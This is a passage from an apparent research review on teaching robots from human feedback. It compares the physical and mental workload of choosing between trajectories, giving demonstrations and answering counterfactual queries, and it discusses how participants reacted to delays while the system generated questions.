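*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compares the effort of choosing between trajectories with that of guiding a robot arm by hand. On a standard workload questionnaire, people rated the physical demand of choosing at 3.8, while those who had guided the arm in the study by Merker and colleagues rated it at 31.7. *Asking Smarter Questions* found no sign that choosing took more mental effort. Each group had only 12 people, and the groups took part in separate studies, but the physical difference is unsurprising. Answering a counterfactual query should take about as little effort as choosing, since the person also watches two runs and gives one answer. But DFA also asks for a demonstration, so it would save physical effort only if it replaced several other demonstrations.

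The time people spend waiting for a question also matters. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), people taught a robot with both demonstrations and choices. They preferred this to demonstrations alone and thought that the robot did the task better, but they didn't find it significantly easier. Several complained that the program took about 45 seconds to come up with each pair of trajectories, and one found it hard to tell what the choice was about. DFA's search could take much longer than that when there are many possible edits. A fair comparison would give everyone the same few minutes with the robot, as Dai and colleagues did, and would count the time spent waiting for questions as well as answering them.
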